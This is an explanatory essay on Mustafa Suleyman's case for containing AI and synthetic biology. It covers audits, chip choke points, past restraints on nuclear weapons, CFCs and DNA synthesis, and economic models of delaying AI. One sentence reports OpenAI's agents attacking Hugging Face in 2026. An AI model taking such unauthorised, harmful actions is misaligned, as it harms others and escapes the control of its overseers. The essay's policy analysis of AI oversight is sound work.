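# Containing powerful technologies: choke points, audits and slowing development to buy time

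## The containment argument

In the debate over dangerous technologies, containment means the ability to monitor and limit a technology's development and spread, and to stop it if necessary. The word owes this meaning to Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and has headed Microsoft's AI division since March 2024. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar applied it to artificial intelligence and to synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. They argue that ethics codes and ordinary regulation will achieve little unless societies also have hard means of control. One of the controls they propose is to slow development deliberately so that safeguards can catch up.

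### The premises

The argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Technologies spread. Almost every basic invention, ploughs and telephones alike, has become cheaper and easier to use, and people everywhere have then taken it up. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, counts a single printing press in Europe in the 1440s and around 1,000 of them fifty years later.
2. No one can call a halt alone. States compete, companies expect enormous profits and researchers publish openly, so many actors will press ahead whatever any one regulator does.
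3. AI and synthetic biology are harder to hold back than earlier technologies, because of four features. Asymmetry means that a small group can do damage out of all proportion to its size. Hyper-evolution is the speed at which the technologies improve and branch out. Omni-use means that one tool serves countless purposes, so that a ban on it also costs people its benefits. Autonomy is the growing capacity of these systems to act without human direction.
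4. Uncontrolled spread threatens states. Suleyman's examples include very large cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. He grants that each may be unlikely, and thinks the scale of the harm makes even a slim chance urgent.
5. Total control threatens liberty. A government frightened enough by such risks may decide to watch everyone all the time. Giving up the technologies is no escape either, in his view: states and companies are unlikely to agree to it, and societies that stagnate technologically tend to collapse.
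6. A tolerable future therefore lies on a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia, and a society needs containment to stay on it.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which generalizes from history. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as only a partial and uneasy exception. No state has used one in war since 1945, but he argues that states still deploy thousands of warheads, that new states keep trying to build them, and that the record of accidents is alarming.

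The opening chapter offers mostly anecdote for the fourth premise. At a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, a professor pointed out that bench-top machines for making DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and concluded that a single person could probably already kill a billion people. Suleyman describes how badly the audience wanted this to be false, but he doesn't support the claim with a calculation, which a sceptic could fairly ask for.

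### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

The book's glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In the third chapter, part of which is reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE* (Rowe, 2025), Suleyman adds that this ability has to hold at any stage of development or deployment, and that it sometimes includes keeping a technology from spreading in the first place. Elsewhere he uses the word for the interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms that would give a society this ability. The name recalls the American policy of containing the Soviet Union during the Cold War. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he thinks keeping AI under human control will take the same kind of long-range plan, though he does not regard technology as a Soviet-style adversary.

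Chapter 1 is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and chapter 13 "Containment Must Be Possible". In the first, Suleyman expects control to fail, given the record of past technologies and the incentives behind the present ones. In the second, he argues that containment is necessary because he sees only catastrophe or dystopia ahead without it, but he does not claim that this makes it possible. *The Coming Wave(2023)* (esse, 2025), a reader's post of excerpts, reproduces a passage from chapter 13 in which he calls containment "not possible in our current world" and proposes measures that might change the conditions that make it so. He expects marginal gains from these measures and warns that the whole effort may fail.

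The two titles fit together best if containment is a matter of degree. A government that can delay a technology's most dangerous applications for two years has not contained the technology, but it has more control over it than a government that cannot delay them at all.

### The ten steps

Chapter 14 lists ten steps, which begin with engineering and widen to treaties and public opinion.

1. Technical safety: a research programme on AI safety and biosafety on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, with a dependable off switch among its aims.
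2. Audits: checks on whether safety measures work as intended.
3. Choke points: use of the narrow places in supply chains to slow development.
4. Makers: critics who help to build the technology instead of commenting on it.
5. Businesses: company structures that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Government: states that build technology themselves, license it and set standards.
7. Alliances: international agreements comparable to the nuclear treaties.
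8. Culture: developers who share their failures openly.
9. Movements: public pressure on everyone named so far.
10. Coherence: work to make the other nine reinforce one another.

Steps 2 and 3 are the ones relevant to slowing a technology down, and they are hard to understand without some idea of how companies produce an AI model.

### Training, weights and compute

A model like those behind today's chatbots is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. When a computer runs the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task, the weights stay fixed.

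Both activities consume computing power, or compute for short. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six FLOP per weight per fragment of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of fragments

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text thus takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a realistic rate for the data-centre chips of 2023, would need about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. Running the finished model takes only about two FLOP per weight for each fragment it reads or writes, though the total becomes large with millions of users.

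At two bytes each, the weights come to 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training at this scale therefore needs a large building full of scarce equipment, but copying the result needs almost none. Suleyman's worry about spread applies fully to the finished model, and any hope of control lies mostly in the training stage. Suleyman put the growth in compute for training large models at a factor of a billion over the decade to 2024.

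### Why audits and choke points need each other

A government can use an audit to learn what a developer is building and whether its safeguards work. Suleyman wanted some of this in law from the start. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asks him which voluntary commitments governments should make mandatory. Suleyman first names "scale audits", which would require companies to disclose the size of their latest model, and then a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching someone to make biological weapons.

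Suppose an auditor finds a dangerous capability in a model that a company plans to release next month, while a competitor is weeks behind with a similar one. Without some way to delay development, the auditor can only warn people. A choke point is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can slow everything that depends on it. In AI, the main candidate is the supply of advanced chips. A government that controls a choke point but lacks audits can slow development, but it has no good way to tell when it should or whose work is dangerous, so it must either slow everyone or guess.

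Suleyman makes modest claims for delay, writing that the wave can be slowed "at least for some period of time and in some ...". Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes his list of uses for the time: more safety measures, tests of the off switch, better defensive technology, stronger states, better regulation, "or even just get that bill passed". The 80,000 Hours version of the ten steps replaces the tenth, coherence, with advice not to rely too much on delay and to look instead for a new and fairly stable state of affairs. In either version, delay is useful only if people use the time to do such work.

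### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, explains why time should be so valuable to a regulator. Collingridge observed that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, habits and other technologies have developed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

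The car shows that a technology's harms can be hard to foresee early and hard to undo later. According to the extract in Rowe, early enthusiasts recommended the car on environmental grounds because it would rid the streets of horse dung. No one then had any conception of global warming. People now know about it, but whole cities depend on the combustion engine.

As a technology spreads, regulators learn more about its harms but find it harder to act on them. Slowing deployment while research continues gives regulators a longer period in which they know enough to act and still can. But if a pause also stops the research that would reveal the harms, regulators will know little more when it ends.

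Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could later correct. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later correct that choice, because no one can recall the copies.

### Suleyman's position since he joined Microsoft

Suleyman was building large models himself when he published the book, and Wiblin asked whether he was speeding up the race he warned about. Suleyman answered that the main danger was the spread of power, not the existence of the models, and that others would build them anyway. He also said he would step back from particular capabilities when the time came, and named autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The argument that others would build the models anyway is weak, because every developer can make it and nobody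 slows down if they all accept it.

At Microsoft he has also used "containment" in a narrower sense. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 he wrote that the industry was putting alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect human values, ahead of containment. He was using containment to mean enforceable limits on what a single AI system can do, whereas the book is about a society's power over a whole technology. A company could set such limits on its own system without any government having power over the technology.

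In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower frontier AI development after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. In an interview on 14 September, Suleyman said that the time for coordination had come, and that coordination meant telling responsible third parties how capable one's models are (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Later that month he told CNBC that the debate about slowing down was responsible, not alarmist, and defended regulation (Financial Express, *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*).

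He went further on 30 November, in an Axios interview summarised in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). He said of AI that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that developers who can't align it should stop entirely. This is a strict condition if anyone applies it. In the reported remarks, he does not say who would judge that a company had failed to align a model, which audits are supposed to settle.

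### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers largely accepted the diagnosis. Bill Gates, in a December 2024 review that esse reposts, called containment the foundation of everything else in managing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, whose review appears in the same post, was convinced by the case for a cluster of mutually reinforcing technologies, but he complained that Suleyman takes exponential progress for granted and disagreed with Suleyman's opposition to releasing powerful models openly. But Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, thought *The Coming Wave* overstated the threat and covered synthetic biology too briefly, as he wrote in his Air University review.

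Reviewers were more critical of the remedies. Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier in October 2023, found the ten steps generally sensible but expected that domestic politics and strategic rivalry would allow only damage limitation. Worley thought bureaucracy and cost made most of the steps unattainable, but granted that they were a good starting point. In *AI’s Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs objected to the Apollo comparison, arguing that a moon landing is a hard engineering task with a clear finish, while international AI safety is closer to ending poverty. They also doubted that any nation or international body could detect and prevent uncontained AI development.

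Gates expressed a similar doubt when he wrote that the development of AI and biotechnology is nearly impossible to monitor. That seems right for a small laboratory or someone running a copied model at home, but much less obviously so for a training run that uses ten thousand chips.

Two objections recur in this criticism and the wider debate. The first is that no one can enforce such controls, because the technology keeps getting cheaper and anyone who evades them gains an advantage. Suleyman told Wiblin that a critic had compared limiting open release to trying to stop rain by catching it in one's hands, and he called this a very good rebuttal. The second is that controls that worked would concentrate power in the governments and companies operating them.

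## How earlier attempts to restrain technologies turned out

Suleyman's premise that technologies always spread and the objection that nobody could enforce controls on AI are both based on the same history. Whether containment has almost never worked depends a good deal on what counts as working. Governments have kept some technologies from spreading widely, delayed others and replaced a few, though it is hard to name a useful technology they have permanently eliminated without a replacement. How they restrained these technologies matters more for AI than a count of successes and failures.

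### Nuclear weapons

The basic physics of a nuclear bomb has been public for decades, but a state that wants one still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is the slow and expensive part. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use around 90 per cent. Modern enrichment plants raise the share by passing uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which separates the isotopes a little. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate of the United Nations system, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as its rough measure of what a first bomb might take.

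The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, puts its controls on this material. Five states that had tested weapons before 1967 may keep them, though they promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and in return they get access to civil nuclear technology. They also accept IAEA inspections, which work much like bookkeeping:

material that should be present = opening stock + receipts − shipments

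Inspectors compare this figure with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The method works only for material that a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that requires signatories to give inspectors wider access and let them take environmental samples.

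In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so his forecast is a guide to a world without restraint, though only a rough one, because he was arguing for a test ban and had reason to sound alarmed. Treaties were also not the only reason the number stayed low. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes.

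The worst known leak came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used them for its weapons programme. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops in several countries to make the components. American and British intelligence, not inspectors, brought the network down in 2003 after tracking a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. By then Libya had a bomb design and many parts, but no working enrichment plant. The network could pass on drawings far more easily than the ability to build and run a plant.

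### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried about experiments that would put genes from tumour viruses into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into them.

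The moratorium applied to laboratory experiments and relied on reputation, without inspections. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders mostly knew one another, and a scientist who violated it would have had trouble publishing the results. Researchers appear to have kept to it.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacterial strains too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, made them a condition of its grants and relied on local committees to check compliance. In 1977 it emerged that a team in San Francisco had used a DNA carrier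 in its insulin research before the institutes had certified it. As years passed without signs of harm, the institutes relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments.

Asilomar is a good example of scientists using a pause to write rules. They stopped for about seven months and went back to work once the rules were written. They had also asked for little, since they delayed a few experiments and gave none up permanently. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building a large secret weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering. It had signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but the convention had no inspectors.

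### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

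The protocol limits production and trade, so that no one has to police millions of refrigerators. Each government reports its figures every year, and the treaty defines national consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments phased them out entirely in those countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010, with small exemptions. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid for poorer members to convert their factories. Every state in the United Nations eventually joined.

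CFCs were easier to restrict because few companies made them. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply, and it came to support international limits in 1986. Large producers could also expect to sell the replacements. Some of these were not ready for sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so the protocol helped create the substitutes that people now credit for its success.

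Members of the Montreal Protocol have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. The protocol's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Governments' own reports had shown no sign of this serious violation, which came to light because anyone with a suitable instrument can measure CFC-11 in the air.

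### DNA synthesis

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies much as they order other supplies. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended attention to the point where a customer's digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. The order is a choke point because most customers find it easier to buy long stretches of DNA than to make them.

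DNA suppliers screen each order with software that compares it to databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Companies began voluntarily screening orders for synthetic DNA in the 2000s. Jonathan Tucker defended the voluntary approach in *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology does. The US health department issued guidance in 2010, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls the first from any national government. Leading suppliers formed a consortium with a common protocol, partly to stop customers from shopping around for a company that didn't screen. But in early 2023, *Safety by design* noted that no government yet required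 screening.

By then the weakness of the voluntary system was well known. Gammack, a supplier whose company screens, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that checks cost money and delay orders, so a competitor that skips them may win the business. In June 2026 leaders of DNA companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the post Suleyman holds, among the other signatories. Companies that already screen would gain from a law that put the same cost on their rivals. That doesn't make them wrong, though Hopkins counts industry capture of the regulator among the risks.

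The US government took a partial step in 2024 with a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

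NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also run mock attacks on the software and the suppliers. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, which laboratories use to make their own DNA. New synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who violates the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation may count against the whole institution.

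Unlike the old guidance, this policy includes a checker and a penalty. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting. But he doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy stops at the US border, does not cover synthesizers already in use, and leaves open other ways of altering DNA.

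The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to bear the cost of complying. NTI wants Congress to merge two existing bills into a law covering every supplier. Even that law would not cover foreign companies that sell elsewhere, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty.

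Screening software also needs constant repair. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned sequences had got past it in computer tests, and the companies concerned had shipped fixes before the study appeared. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call DNA synthesis an outstanding choke point and want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds such efforts, but concede that screening may become less robust than they had hoped.

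It's too early to say whether any of this has worked. There is no publicly documented attack using DNA ordered from a company, but such attacks would be rare even without screening, so their absence is weak evidence that screening works.

### The Ottoman limits on printing

Suleyman cites the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press as a restraint that failed. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death, and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Muslims in the empire had no presses of their own until 1727, when Ibrahim Müteferrika received permission to print secular books in Ottoman Turkish.

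Historians now doubt parts of this account. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz traced the story of the two decrees to later European writers and found no good evidence that the sultans had issued them. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. Some scholars explain the delay by weak demand, since the empire had many skilled copyists and Arabic-script type was expensive. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin still think that rulers restricted the press to protect the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy.

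The Ottoman case is poor evidence for Suleyman whether or not there was a ban. If there was no ban, no restraint failed. If there was one, it held back printing among Muslims for more than two centuries, far longer than anyone proposes to delay AI. The empire may have lost a great deal of learning as a result, but that is an objection to the ban's aim and doesn't show that rulers couldn't enforce it.

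### What made restraint easier

The table compares these cases with AI. Its entries are rough judgements, and the one for recombinant DNA describes the field in 1974.

| Case | Scarce physical input | Producers | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few states | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Imported fuel for power stations, none for the bomb | Very high |
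| Recombinant DNA | None that lasted | Few laboratories | Poor | Safer strains and laboratories | Considerable |
| CFCs | None, though production needs chemical plants | Few companies | Good, from air samples | Yes, within years | Low |
| DNA synthesis | Custom-made DNA | Many companies, plus benchtop machines | Poor after delivery | Other ways to obtain or alter DNA | Low for most states |
| Ottoman printing | Presses and metal type | Few printers | Good for books on open sale | Copyists | Low |
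| Frontier AI | Advanced chips | Few chip suppliers and few developers | Good for large data centres, poor for the work inside them | Older chips and better algorithms, in part | High |

Conditions strongly favoured the protection of the ozone layer, because there were few producers of the harmful chemicals, they had replacements to sell, and violations could be detected in the air. Nuclear weapons are the more interesting case for AI, because states badly wanted them and most still never acquired them. The scarcity of fissile material, alliances and pressure from the great powers probably each explain part of this.

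These cases show that restraint sometimes works, but they don't yield a success rate. Writers on AI policy return to the same few cases because they are famous and well documented, so the cases may not be typical. Suleyman's examples have a similar problem, since a history of technologies that changed the world will consist mostly of technologies that spread. A weapon that governments dropped early may have left little record. Nobody has a complete list of attempts at restraint to sample fairly, and even with one, people would disagree about whether nine nuclear states is a success.

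AI resembles nuclear weapons in needing a scarce physical input and having high military value, and it resembles CFCs in having a small number of leading producers. But it has no equivalent of the gases that replaced CFCs, because the general ability that customers pay for is often the same one that makes a powerful model dangerous. Outsiders also have no measurement like an air sample, which they could take without anyone's permission, to find out what a developer has trained.

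The ease of copying a trained model also makes AI harder to restrain. Khan's customers still had to build a factory after buying the drawings, while someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it.

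## What a delay buys and what it costs

Most proposed AI controls would only delay dangerous systems. A government deciding whether to use them therefore needs a rough estimate of what a few months are worth. A delay does good if what people achieve or learn in the extra time outweighs the loss from getting AI's benefits later.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, doubles every d months. If developers stop for T months and then continue at the old pace, capability will stand at this fraction of the level it would otherwise have reached:

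2^(−T/d)

If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves it at about 77 per cent of its undelayed level (2^(−1.5/4), counting six weeks as 1.5 months). A six-month delay leaves it at 35 per cent, and a one-year delay at 12.5 per cent.

Developers still reach every level of capability, but six weeks later. If the danger begins at a particular level, people have six more weeks to prepare for it. The formula also assumes that everything driving the growth stops during the delay, which is often false.

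### A simple test

A delay pays if

fall in the probability of disaster × loss from disaster > monthly benefits × months of delay

Months of the technology's benefits are a convenient unit for measuring the loss. If a disaster would be as bad as losing 1,000 months of benefits, a six-month delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 6/1,000, or 0.6 percentage points. A fall from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would be enough.

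With this loss, each further month of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.1 points. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk every month, the first month removes half a point. After about 31 months the risk is down to 2 per cent, another month would remove only 0.1 points, and there is no reason to wait longer. If safety work removed only a hundredth of the risk each month, even the first month's reduction would only equal the loss.

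The test is hard to apply because nobody can measure a fall of 0.6 points in the risk from AI, and estimates of that risk differ by far more. It also leaves out some losses. A disaster that killed everyone would destroy what people enjoy without AI, along with all future generations, and someone who counts those losses would put the figure far above 1,000 months. Finally, the test treats the benefits as only delayed, although a patient who dies in the meantime never gets them.

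A delay also leaves in place the danger from systems already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard, which builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger model. A pause suspends the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. On this account, slower progress with no improvement in safety would be worse than fast progress, because people would go through all the same steps and spend more months exposed to each model.

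### Waiting in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may prove disastrous. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

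In one worked example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability to about 8 per cent. Half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

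A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it could do is large. Faster improvement increases the damage if things go wrong, and it makes the distant future so valuable that waiting a few years sacrifices comparatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, a delay leaves fewer sectors exposed when the disaster comes, but it doesn't make a disaster less likely, which it does in the simple test. The delay helps only because people learn by waiting, since the warning arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this assumption is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, but they grant that people might learn more from early use, which would favour trials in a few sectors. According to Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo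 (2026), a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this, and so can a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Both remedies slow adoption, but neither would stop a developer from training a dangerous AI model.

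### How much risk growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what chance of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth it as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about six, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. Another year of AI thus costs 0.01 × 6, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption, and gains 10 per cent. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and staying alive means more, so at some point they should stop.

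How long to run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. Assuming a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction and a coefficient of 1, Jones finds it best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, it is best not to start in either case. Jones says he made up both annual risks for illustration.

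In his second model, people take the whole risk at once, and the highest chance of extinction they would accept is 4.9 per cent with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9 per cent with a coefficient of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, these limits rise to 29 and 26.5 per cent, because people are weighing one risk of death against another. Much of the economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends on the medical advances it might bring.

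Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, so his limits apply only once further waiting would no longer help. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, then corrected an error in the code in August 2025. With the correction, some pause is best for certain parameter values.

### When to launch

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long to wait before launching AI that far surpasses human abilities. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was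 below 97 per cent.

People can also wait while safety improves. The table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting the future.

| Yearly fall in remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
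| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the row for 10 per cent, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year would lower it by about two points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and roughly four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. Long delays are justified only when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it is slower, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify those deaths, and if it is faster, the risk soon falls low enough to launch.

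A 19 per cent chance of killing everyone is an alarming risk to accept. It follows from leaving out future generations and from the prospect of lives 35 times as long. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if one counts future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, where a reader predicted that people would quote it as vague support for speeding up. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's way of counting all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

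A later version of Bostrom's model matters more for policy. Safety researchers can probably work much faster once they have the actual system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25 per cent for a year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the fast progress does. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry now and pause later. This assumes that somebody will be able to impose the pause when the system is most valuable and rivals are closest. A government that waits until then to build its means of control will probably be too late.

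### Speeding up the defences

A government can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. If a dangerous capability is 12 months away and the defence against it is 18 months away, the world will be exposed for six months. A government can close the gap by delaying the capability, funding faster work on the defence, or both. Funding the defence is usually the better place to start because it doesn't postpone anyone's benefits.

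Protective and dangerous technologies are hard to tell apart. A program that finds security holes helps both the company that repairs them and the criminal who uses them to break in. It is also not obvious that research should always move away from the riskier path. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, modelled two competing lines of research with uncertain harms and found a motive to put more research into the harmful one.

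Better safety techniques can backfire. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that selfish actors will accept larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. A developer might be willing to launch a system with a 10 per cent chance of disaster but not one with a 20 per cent chance. If a new technique cuts the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, this developer will launch, exposing everyone else to a danger they would otherwise have been spared. Such cases are a reason to combine work on defences with some power to stop a launch.

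### Wasted time, patients and rivals

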